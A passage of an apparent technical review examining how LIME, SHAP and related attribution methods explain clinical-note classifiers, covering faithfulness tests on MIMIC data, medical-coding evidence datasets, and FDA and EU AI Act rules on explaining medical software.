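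In *Hybrid text representation for explainable suicide risk identification on social media*, Naseem, Khushi and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to a transformer that estimated suicide risk from posts. The highest-scoring words were those most relevant to mental health and suicide. This result is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since almost any competent classifier would respond to such words.

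Psychiatric notes also differ from the posts because they routinely contain sentences such as "denies suicidal ideation", which people seldom write about themselves online. A model trained on posts may therefore treat a routine denial as a warning sign, and testing it on social media would not reveal the error. Such a test would also miss a problem with SHAP, which can give positive scores to words inside a denial even when the model handles the denial correctly, as the "no chest pain" example shows.

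### What researchers have published since

SHAP has become the usual choice in some areas of medicine. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 review of models that detect depression, found that 70% of its studies used SHAP as their main explanatory tool, 15% used LIME, 5% used both and 10% used neither. These models don't all read text. In the review's example of a helpful explanation, insomnia accounts for 20% of a patient's risk, loss of pleasure for 35% and earlier treatment for 18%. These are clearly defined inputs, like the columns of a table.

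SHAP is less convenient for long notes. A 2026 study of biomedical literature, *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, calls it impractical for BERT models reading up to 512 tokens and instead uses a large language model to judge which words mattered. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) also avoided SHAP in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* because of the computation it requires on long sequences.

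Bakumenko and colleagues predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One network processes hourly values of 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A BERT-type model processes up to 8,192 tokens of notes, and a logistic regression combines the two estimates. On 2,448 MIMIC stays, the combined model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 89.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the notes model alone.

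They explain the notes model with Integrated Gradients, which measures how the prediction responds as the note's embeddings gradually replace those of a blank text. The output is two short lists, one of terms that raise the predicted risk, such as "poor prognosis" and "opacification", and one of terms that lower it, such as "transfer to step-down" and "nsr" (normal sinus rhythm). The strongest terms come with a snippet of the surrounding text.

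Their software joins common negations to the next word, so a clinician sees "denies pain" as a single item, which is easier to read than separate scores for "denies" and "pain". However, it joins the words after scoring them, so it can't correct a misleading score. It also merges frequent duplicates and shows only the highest score, which hides how much the repeated mentions contributed together.

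If the phrase "poor prognosis" appears in a note, a member of staff has already judged that the patient is likely to do badly, and the model's estimate may simply reflect that judgement. Knowing this would help a clinician, who might otherwise treat the estimate as a second opinion.

The simplest and most secure part of the explanation is how much the notes and the measurements each moved the combined score. The system can calculate this exactly because the final step is a weighted sum. In 16.1% of stays the two models pointed in opposite directions, and 27.9% of those patients died. When both pointed to low risk, 3.8% died. Telling clinicians when the models disagree seems sensible because it shows them which part of the record to reread. But the evaluation was retrospective and used one hospital's data, so it can't show whether the display would change their decisions.

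Two other recent studies use LIME or SHAP on hospital text. *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* (2025) applies both methods to models that sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal. A radiologist can quickly judge whether the highlighted words are plausible, because the report normally states the finding. For the same reason, she has little need for the explanation if she is already reading the report. The explanation would be more useful to someone checking a model that sorts thousands of reports for research.

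*A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (2026) classifies respiratory diseases in children from the records of one Indian hospital. It represents the free text as TF-IDF values and uses SHAP partly to look for leakage, where the input gives away the answer. For example, a discharge note might name the disease the model is supposed to predict. This is a good use of SHAP because a developer can follow up a suspicious word by deleting it and retraining the model. The free text improved performance only modestly, and the model had just 896 training examples, so the study provides little evidence of how well SHAP works on rich clinical notes.

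*Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (Sun, 2026) applied LIME and SHAP to ClinicalBERT, but the text was generated from a table, not written by clinicians. The table came from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and had columns such as age, diagnosis, stress level and sleep quality. Sun's software turned each row into descriptive sentences. The explanations identified the attributes that contributed most, so they amount to explanations of a table. The sentences contain none of the shorthand, copied passages or varied denials that make real notes hard to explain.

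Sun's performance figures also contain an error. The paper reports an F1 score of 90.6% for ClinicalBERT, which is higher than both its precision (90.5%) and its recall (90.4%). F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, whether for one class or averaged over several, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The discrepancy is tiny, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between the models in the paper.

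Some researchers have concluded that clinicians need something other than word scores. In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue that a SHAP plot handed to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation is just more data to interpret. They describe a system that predicts suicide risk from clinical notes with a decision-tree ensemble, then passes the main SHAP factors to a large language model, which writes them up as a narrative in the format of SAFE-T, a standard framework for assessing suicide risk. Kandala and colleagues propose having the language model also draw on clinical guidelines and the patient's history.

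A narrative is easier to read than the scores behind it, but it can't be more faithful than they are. Kandala and colleagues assume that LIME and SHAP excel at producing technically faithful output, but the mathematical results don't support this. If SHAP gives "pain" a positive score in "no chest pain", the language model writing the narrative could turn that score into a sentence about the patient's pain. They acknowledge that language models can also introduce invented or unfaithful content. Their paper describes a design but doesn't report a trial of it.

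### Text models that hospitals run

Hospitals run models that read clinical notes, but little public documentation describes the explanations clinicians see. In mental health screening, Kandala and colleagues report an "almost total lack of clinically integrated XAI [explainable AI] systems".

The best-tested deployed text model is a screening tool for opioid use disorder. Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, evaluated it by comparing the 16 months before its introduction with the eight months after. The tool used a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns in text, to screen the notes of hospitalised adults in real time. When it identified a patient at risk, the record system recommended a consultation with an addiction specialist.

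The share of patients who completed a consultation was 1.35% before the hospital introduced the tool and 1.51% after, which met the study's standard for being no worse than usual care. The odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 9% to 70% lower). The readmission result is encouraging, but it was a secondary outcome, and other changes at the hospital could explain it because the study only compared periods before and after the tool's introduction.

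Afshar and colleagues evaluated the screening process as a whole and did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so the study provides no evidence for or against LIME or SHAP. It does show that a text model can be worth testing in a hospital before settling how to explain it. A mistaken alert here does much less harm than a wrong treatment, because it leads to an unnecessary conversation with a specialist, who assesses the patient independently.

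Hospital staff probably see highlighted text most often in commercial coding software. These products typically show a suggested billing code with the passage that supports it, which suits coders, but vendors publish little about how the software selects the passage. A dictionary match, a hand-written rule, attention weights or an attribution method could all produce highlighting that looks much the same to the coder. These products shouldn't count as clinical uses of LIME or SHAP without evidence that one of those methods produces the highlights.

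### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

In the United States, the information that accompanies a recommendation can help determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, finds some helpful clarifications in the revision but no fundamental move towards deregulation.

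To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

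Many clinical text models could meet the second criterion. The full guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists discharge summaries among the acceptable inputs and gives a radiologist's written report as an example. The third criterion normally excludes software that gives a single diagnosis or instruction, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for use in planning.

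For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant details and point out missing or unexpected data. FDA also says clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to the patient, such as how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline.

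The guidance does not mention LIME, SHAP or attribution scores. Its closest example is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. FDA treats this software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and provides nothing to help the clinician understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

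A list of SHAP scores might address the third objection but not the other two, and FDA does not promise to accept one. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may use another approach if it enables independent review. FDA notes that some developers will need usability testing to find out whether their approach works.

Usability testing can show that clinicians understand an explanation, but not that it is faithful to the model. The classifier that estimated a 61% risk of death did so because of a row of asterisks. If its explanation had highlighted "COPD" and "consolidation" instead, a clinician could have found both words in the note, agreed that they mattered and wrongly believed that she had reviewed the basis of the estimate. The guidance sets no numerical test that would catch this, although it calls for details of the validation data, which might lead a careful reader to ask about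 templates.

Some software counts as a device however good its explanations are. FDA holds that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for an independent review, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device. A product built like Bakumenko and colleagues' model would also have trouble meeting the first criterion, because it analyses hourly measurements, and FDA classes hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. Software that fails a criterion is a device but isn't banned, and FDA's existing policies determine what the manufacturer must do.

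### The European rules and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software can fall into this class in two ways. Annex I covers products that fall under existing safety laws, including the medical device regulations, and require an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as triaging emergency patients.

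Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets requirements for high-risk systems, of which Articles 13 and 14 are the most relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must include information relevant to explaining the output, where applicable. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools, and who stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

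LIME and SHAP could serve as such tools, but neither article names them or treats attribution scores as sufficient. The duties also haven't started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, delayed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The timetable is now:

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
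|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III uses | Transparency to deployers, and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex I products, including medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

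If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the list in the Act's Annex I.

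Article 50 of the EU AI Act is already in force. Its purpose is to prevent impersonation and deceit, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, so it has little to do with explaining predictions. For example, a label that identifies a summary as AI-generated doesn't show which parts of the record the model used.

Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a patient would normally ask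 the hospital, not the software company.

The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms. It therefore doesn't apply to a diagnostic tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, though it could cover an emergency triage system. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, adds that Article 86 matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law.

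artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not change the article. But the amendment postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether a patient can use the right before then.

When the right does apply, a list of word scores is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose a triage system gives a patient low priority and a nurse accepts the result. The patient is entitled to know the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. SHAP scores might help explain those elements if they are faithful to the model, but they don't show whether the nurse read the note, questioned the result or had the authority to overrule it.

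## Computational tests of LIME and SHAP on clinical notes

Researchers can test whether highlighted words are stable, faithful or plausible without asking clinicians to make decisions with them. Tests on clinical notes so far suggest that the top one or two words in a LIME explanation usually affect the model's prediction, but they give little evidence that the other listed words do. Researchers have tested SHAP less, though it did better than LIME in a comparison where the right answer was known. Most of the tests are small, and some use measures that can mislead.

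### Deleting the highlighted words

The usual test of faithfulness deletes the words with the highest scores and runs the model again. Let $f(x)$ be the model's estimate for a note $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the note without the highlighted words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the estimate changes when the model loses the words it used. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the estimate. In the invented note with the row of asterisks, deleting "COPD" and "consolidation" lowered the risk from 61% to 60%, a comprehensiveness of 0.01. Deleting the asterisks lowered it to 7%, a comprehensiveness of 0.54.

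A deletion curve gives more detail. The tester removes words one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plots the model's estimate after each removal. If the high-scoring words matter to the model, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. Testers usually compare this curve with one for words removed at random, since almost any deletion changes the estimate a little.

The main weakness of deletion tests is that the shortened text is unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting "pneumonia" might leave "treated for with antibiotics". If the model's estimate then falls, the cause may be the loss of real evidence or just an erratic response to a broken sentence. LIME and SHAP also compute their scores from copies of the note with words removed, so a deletion test partly checks how well the scores predict the model's response to the same kind of altered text. The scores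 could pass the test and still describe the model's behavior on real notes badly.

Repetition causes a second problem. If a note contains both "HTN" and "hypertension", a faithful explanation that ranks "HTN" first can appear to fail, because "hypertension" keeps the estimate unchanged when "HTN" is removed.

Deletion scores are also a poor way to compare models, because some models react more strongly than others to any missing text. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, warn that earlier studies may have drawn misleading conclusions from such comparisons.

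### Retraining the model after each deletion

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address the first two problems by retraining the model. They mask the top-scoring 10% of words in every document, train a new model on the masked documents, compute new scores and mask the next 10%. Retraining addresses the first problem because the new model's training data includes the same kind of gaps. Computing new scores addresses repetition because once "HTN" is masked, a faithful method should rank "hypertension" highly in the next round.

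They compare the retrained models with others trained on randomly masked text. A score of 0 means that a method identified important words no better than chance, and 100 means that masking the words it ranked highest removed all useful information. Two of their eight datasets consist of MIMIC notes averaging more than 2,200 tokens. The gradient method in the table scores a word by how much the output changes when the model's input for that word changes slightly. LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order, and RoBERTa is closely related to BERT.

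| Method | Diabetes, LSTM | Anaemia, LSTM | Diabetes, RoBERTa | Anaemia, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 66.5 | 7.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient | 57.4 | 1.0 | 57.9 | 18.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.4 | 4.9 | 26.1 | 12.5 |

Attention did well on diabetes but barely beat chance on anaemia, with the same model type and hospital. A method's results on one clinical task are therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness on another. Integrated Gradients, which Bakumenko and colleagues used to explain their mortality model, scored below the plain gradient in three of the four columns, although the margins of error for RoBERTa are wide.

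Madsen and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. They considered SHAP infeasible because the test requires scores for every document in every round. Because the test also retrains the model, its result describes a type of model rather than the particular copy a hospital uses.

Masking can also reveal the diagnosis. Suppose a method masks "insulin" in the notes of patients with diabetes but not in the notes of other patients. The next model can learn that a visible "insulin" means no diabetes, which keeps its accuracy high. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

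### LIME on 467 kidney-stone summaries

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) reports three small tests of LIME on a model that classifies hospital stays as long or short. The researchers took 467 MIMIC discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones and labelled each stay long or short relative to the group's median. They then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, to predict the label from the first 1,024 tokens of each summary.

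The model was probably not very accurate. *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) used the same 467 summaries, 249 labelled "long" and 218 labelled "short". Its ModernBERT classifier, with the same token limit, was right 67% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every stay "long".

The first test used deletion curves for 20 discharge summaries. Removing LIME's top one or two words usually caused a sharp drop in the model's confidence, and the curve was nearly flat after the third or fourth word. Random deletions caused a more gradual decline. This is decent evidence that LIME's top-ranked words were faithful, at least by the standard of a deletion test. Random words are an easy comparison, though, because most words in a discharge summary matter very little.

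Miok and colleagues conclude that the remaining words in the top ten contribute little, and that long lists encourage people to read too much into weak signals. The curve could also flatten because the first deletions have already removed most of the model's confidence, or because the later words repeat information that is still elsewhere in the note. Deleting each word on its own from the intact note would help to separate these explanations. In any case, displaying the tenth word as prominently as the first is hard to justify.

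In the second test, Miok and colleagues collected the top ten words from each of 20 explanations and counted how often each word appeared. The most common entries included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After filtering these out, they found more medical terms near the top, such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

They treat the function words and symbols as a weakness of LIME, but that doesn't follow from the count alone. Almost every summary contains "and", while only some mention a cystoscopy, so common words have an advantage in any tally across patients. "No" is also meaningful in clinical text. The underscores in these notes replace personal details that MIMIC's curators removed, and their number could be related to how much happened during a stay. If the model did rely on underscores, LIME was right to list them, and filtering them out would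 make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. A developer would want to see them for the same reason as the asterisks.

For the third test, Miok and colleagues wrote a 37-word note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain. They used LIME to make 500 copies with words missing, and 86 of them (17.2%) received a probability of a long stay above 0.75. One copy scored 0.778 although it lacked "kidney", "chest" and the whole plan except "for nitroglycerin". Some of the high-scoring copies had only ten tokens left.

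The test shows that the model can be confident about text no clinician would write. Miok and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw in methods that rely on altered copies, but the test does not establish that. The paper does not give the probability for the intact note, so readers cannot tell whether altering the note changed the probability or whether it was already near 0.778. The intact note was also unusual for this model, which was trained on much longer summaries of patients with kidney stones, while the note was a few lines about a suspected heart attack. High confidence in a broken copy doesn't necessarily make LIME's scores misleading. It does if the model responds to words differently in broken text than in real notes, which the test did not examine.

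Miok and colleagues mention instability in LIME's scores in their abstract, and say in their conclusions that the third test shows it indirectly. But they did not run LIME twice on the same note and compare the results. They also discuss SHAP throughout the paper without testing it, so the three tests provide evidence only about LIME.

### How explanations change with the number of copies

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* tested the stability of LIME's explanations on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. It fine-tuned three BERT-type classifiers and ran LIME on the same predictions with different numbers of altered copies of the text, from 1,000 to 7,000. It then compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000 copies. The text and the model stayed the same, so any difference came from LIME.

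On the symptom descriptions, the explanations were 84% similar on average, where 100% means identical, and the lowest similarity was 73%. On film reviews, which were longer, the average was 71.5%. With fewer than 4,000 copies, small changes in that number greatly affected the explanations of the film reviews.

An average of 84% is fairly reassuring for a short text if users concentrate on the top of the list, but less so for hospital notes. The film reviews suggest that similarity falls as texts get longer, although the different subject matter and models could also play a part. In Madsen and colleagues' version of the same collection, film reviews average 181 tokens, less than a tenth of the average for their MIMIC notes. Patients also wrote the symptom descriptions in ordinary sentences, with little of the shorthand and copying found in staff notes.

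### Checking LIME and SHAP against a model's own weights

For most neural networks, the correct explanation of a prediction is unknown, so *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) included models simple enough for their predictions to be explained directly. The models predicted death in hospital from MIMIC notes that imitate what staff would know at admission. One of the simple models was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, where multiplying each word's value by its weight gives that word's true contribution to the prediction.

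For one note, the researchers compared the top words from LIME and SHAP with the words that truly contributed most to the model's estimate. SHAP's list was nearly perfect, except that it left out the placeholder that stood for any number and included "coumadin", a blood thinner, which was not on the true list. LIME's list shared only two words with the true list, "intubated" and a shortened form of "unresponsive". A clinician who saw only LIME's list would have learned little about why this model gave its estimate.

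LIME's failure is surprising, because Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply that it ranks words correctly for linear models of this kind, given enough copies. The most likely reason is that Naylor and colleagues used the tabular version of LIME, since the software library they name works on tables. A table of notes needs a column for every word in the vocabulary, so LIME must estimate a very large number of scores, and sampling noise could obscure most of them. If so, the result is evidence against using tabular LIME on text, and weaker evidence against the standard text version.

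The model in this test was also easy for SHAP to explain. A logistic regression adds up the contributions of separate words, so the effect of "pain" on the total does not depend on whether "no" comes before it. In BERT-type models, a word's effect can depend on the words around it, so SHAP's success here doesn't show that it would explain them equally well. Naylor and colleagues found a similar pattern with an explainable boosting machine, but that model is easy to explain for the same reason, since it adds up a separate curve for each word.

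They then tried to measure the quality of explanations with two general-purpose scores. Infidelity measures how poorly the word scores predict the change in output when random noise is added to the input. Sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, when about a tenth of the words are replaced with similar ones. Lower infidelity is better, and lower sensitivity means a steadier explanation.

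| Model | Explanation | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | True contributions | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Boosting machine | LIME | 0.00348 | 0.67 |
| Boosting machine | SHAP | 0.00333 | 0.40 |
| Boosting machine | True contributions | 0.00359 | 2.10 |

SHAP has a better infidelity score than the true contributions for both models, and LIME scores better than they do for the boosting machine. No explanation can be more faithful than the truth, so infidelity is not a reliable guide to faithfulness here. LIME also scores only slightly worse than SHAP on the logistic regression, although their lists for the example note differ greatly. Naylor and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and recommend finding better ways to apply the measure to text.

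The sensitivity scores show that the true contributions changed most when the text changed, while SHAP's scores changed least. Part of the gap may be due to units, because the contributions in a logistic regression add up to log-odds, whereas LIME and SHAP usually explain the probability. But an approximation can also look stable because it smooths over real changes in what the model uses, so choosing an explanation method only for its stability could mean choosing the less faithful one.

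The most accurate model in the study was BigBird, a BERT-type model for long texts. Naylor and colleagues explained it with two gradient-based methods but gave no LIME or SHAP results for it, so their comparison doesn't cover the kind of model that most needs a post-hoc explanation.

### Comparing highlights with the evidence that coders mark

Medical coders need to see the passage that justifies a code, so researchers can test plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with passages that coders have marked. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public dataset for this purpose. Professional coders marked the words in MIMIC charts that supported each code, usually about two tokens at a time.

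Two inpatient coders reviewed 302 hospital stays and marked enough evidence to justify each code, a total of 3,934 passages. Two coders who specialise in billing for doctors' services reviewed 52 stays and marked all the evidence they could find, a total of 5,563 passages.

The coders often disagreed at first. Each pair independently marked the same three charts, and Cheng and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The inpatient pair scored 0.53 and the billing pair 0.24. Some coders had marked the same fact in different places, some had included optional codes that others left out, and one billing coder lacked experience. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor settled the rest, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. This shows that coders can reach a consensus, but two coders working alone would still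 often mark different words.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared the two teams on the notes both had marked, where they had assigned 331 of the same codes. If the billing team had found all the evidence, its passages should have included everything the inpatient team marked. The inpatient evidence was a strict subset of the billing evidence for only 55 codes. That count may leave out codes for which the two teams marked exactly the same words, but it is still far lower than Beckh and colleagues expected.

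Such gaps lower the scores of good explanations. For example, a note might mention hypertension four times while the coder marks only one mention. An explanation that highlights all four finds the marked passage, but only a quarter of its highlights count as correct, so its F1 score is 0.40. Standard text LIME is especially prone to this penalty because it deletes all occurrences of a word together and gives them a single score.

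#### Gradient and attention methods did better

Edin and colleagues used MDACE to compare LIME and Kernel SHAP with methods that use the model's internal values. They trained a coding model ten times with different random seeds and tested the explanations on 61 discharge summaries. They also introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies a word's attention weight by its "input times gradient" score. That score combines the numbers that represent the word in the model with the output's response to small changes in them. The product is high only if both scores are high.

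The table gives results for the ordinary version of the model, with F1 as a percentage. The last column gives the share of cases in which no word scored high enough to highlight.

| Method | Average F1 | Standard deviation over ten training runs | No highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9 | 3.2 | 5.2% |
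| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.2 | 3.0% |

Edin and colleagues report that AttInGrad gave more plausible explanations than every other method they tried, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. It also did better than attention on their deletion tests, though it was slightly worse than the gradient methods on sufficiency. AttInGrad needs roughly one extra calculation per code, or about a dozen for a typical discharge summary, while LIME by default runs the model 5,000 times. Beckh and colleagues consider both LIME and Kernel SHAP unsuitable for medical coding because they need too much computation.

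Attention and gradient scores often ranked different words as most important. Attention scores also varied a lot between training runs, and Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. These tokens made up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the passages that coders marked. In training runs where attention gave them more weight, its highlights were less plausible and less faithful.

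They suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding text at the positions of these tokens, and that the positions change from one training run to the next. Something similar might explain a few of the symbols in Miok and colleagues' LIME lists. The model may have used a comma's position to store information about the whole sentence, so deleting the comma could change the prediction even though the comma means nothing to a clinician.

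#### Some overlap in about 80% of cases

It is hard to tell from an F1 of 41.5 what a coder would see in practice, so Beckh and colleagues used simpler categories. They applied AttInGrad to two of the models that Edin and colleagues had trained and checked 586 marked passages. With the better model, the highlights included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer.

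The 80% figure is for AttInGrad, so it is not evidence that LIME or SHAP would do as well. It is also generous, because the models tended to highlight more than the coders had marked, often the same diagnosis in several places, which raises the chance that at least one highlighted token is correct. Beckh and colleagues chose the two models because they had the best explanation scores, so a model chosen for its coding accuracy might do worse.

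But many of the apparent misses were reasonable. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, read the highlights that shared no token with the coders' evidence and judged that about half had the same meaning, such as "obese" for "obesity". A coder would probably accept these, although the researchers recommend an expert check.

Other errors could mislead readers. For a code meaning shingles, a model highlighted "acyclovir", a drug that treats it, and for depression it highlighted "anxiety" as well. Both words may have influenced the model, in which case highlighting them was faithful, but a prescription is weak evidence for a diagnosis, and anxiety is a different condition from depression. Capital letters also caused errors when the tokenizer cut "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine pieces and neither model identified the right ones.

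The test also left out wrong suggestions, the cases in which a coder most needs help, because no coder had marked evidence for them. It did include 212 passages for codes that the better model had failed to suggest. A plausible highlight could make it harder for a coder to notice that a suggested code is wrong. Edin and colleagues similarly warn that an explanation of a wrong prediction can look plausible only if it does not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

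#### A newer evidence dataset

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* that MDACE marks too little evidence and that its codes differ too much from the original MIMIC codes. For their replacement dataset, medical professionals marked an average of 36 passages per note in 150 newer MIMIC notes, compared with 14 per note in MDACE. The passages are also longer, at about five tokens each.

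On this dataset, attention scored an F1 of only 8.8% for the best of three coding models, even when a highlighted word counted as correct wherever it appeared in the note. Gemini 2 Flash, a generative model now several generations old, scored 37.3% when the researchers asked it to find the evidence for each code.

The comparison probably understates how well attention performs. Li and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the most attention, apparently for each code, but the experts marked only about 13 tokens per code on average. A list of 200 tokens that contained all 13 would score only about 12%. In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, Li and colleagues used 50 tokens, and attention still scored only about 12%, so list length alone doesn't explain its poor result.

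Gemini processes the note independently of the coding model, so the passages it selects could help a coder check a code but do not explain why the coding model suggested it.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* that a state-of-the-art system predicted codes more accurately than human coders did, but that using it with the explanation methods then available still required professional coders' expertise.

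### Proposed repairs

#### Keeping only the keywords

*TT-XAI* is the most direct attempt to repair LIME for clinical notes. Miok and colleagues returned to the kidney-stone summaries and used software that links neighbouring words in a network and picks out the ones that connect many others. They used these keywords as a shorter input for the classifier and as a list of the only words that LIME could delete. That list also included terms found by a program that recognises drug names and related details.

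With a limit of 512 tokens, shortening the notes to keywords raised accuracy from 63.8% to 74.1%. The paper also reports that F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.767, and describes these figures as macro-averages, meaning averages of the scores for long and short stays. They cannot be, because a macro-averaged F1 for two classes is never higher than the accuracy. They are probably F1 scores for long stays alone. If so, labelling every stay long would have scored 0.70, slightly better than the model that read the original text. The gain in accuracy is therefore safer evidence that keywords helped.

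Restricting LIME's deletions also improved its explanations. Over 20 correctly predicted long stays, the average area under the deletion curve fell from 0.742 to 0.668. If the model had depended heavily on the function words that LIME listed in the earlier study, barring LIME from choosing them should have made the curve fall more slowly. It fell faster, which suggests that at least some of those words' scores were noise.

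The evidence is thin, though. The paper gives no margin of error for the two areas. Some keywords are phrases of two or three words, so the new method may have deleted more text at each step, which would lower the curve by itself. Miok and colleagues describe the restricted explanations as more stable but report no repeated runs of LIME. For the study, three medical specialists rated explanations written by a generative model, not LIME's word lists.

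The keyword software ignored words shorter than three letters, including "no" and abbreviations such as "CP" and "MI", so "no chest pain" could reach the classifier as "chest pain". This may do little harm when predicting length of stay, because the topics in a summary contain much of the useful information, but it could be dangerous in a model that decides whether a patient has a symptom. LIME could not reveal the problem, because the missing "no" would not be in the text it was explaining.

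#### Filtering words and scoring phrases

Software can also hide unhelpful words after scoring them. Edin and colleagues set the scores of punctuation and similar tokens to zero, which raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%. Beckh and colleagues recommend highlighting whole words instead of fragments such as "pirin" from "aspirin". Joining fragments is harmless, but a filter that hides symbols would have hidden the asterisks in the invented note. Showing the filtered list to coders and the full one to developers would be a sensible compromise.

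In their earlier paper, Miok and colleagues recommend scoring phrases or medical concepts, so that "chronic kidney disease" gets one score instead of three. They also suggest using altered copies that read more like real notes. Both ideas fit the mathematics. For example, scoring "no chest pain" as a unit removes the misleading positive scores for "chest" and "pain". But Miok and colleagues report no results for either idea, and someone would still have to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

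#### Changing the surrogate or the model

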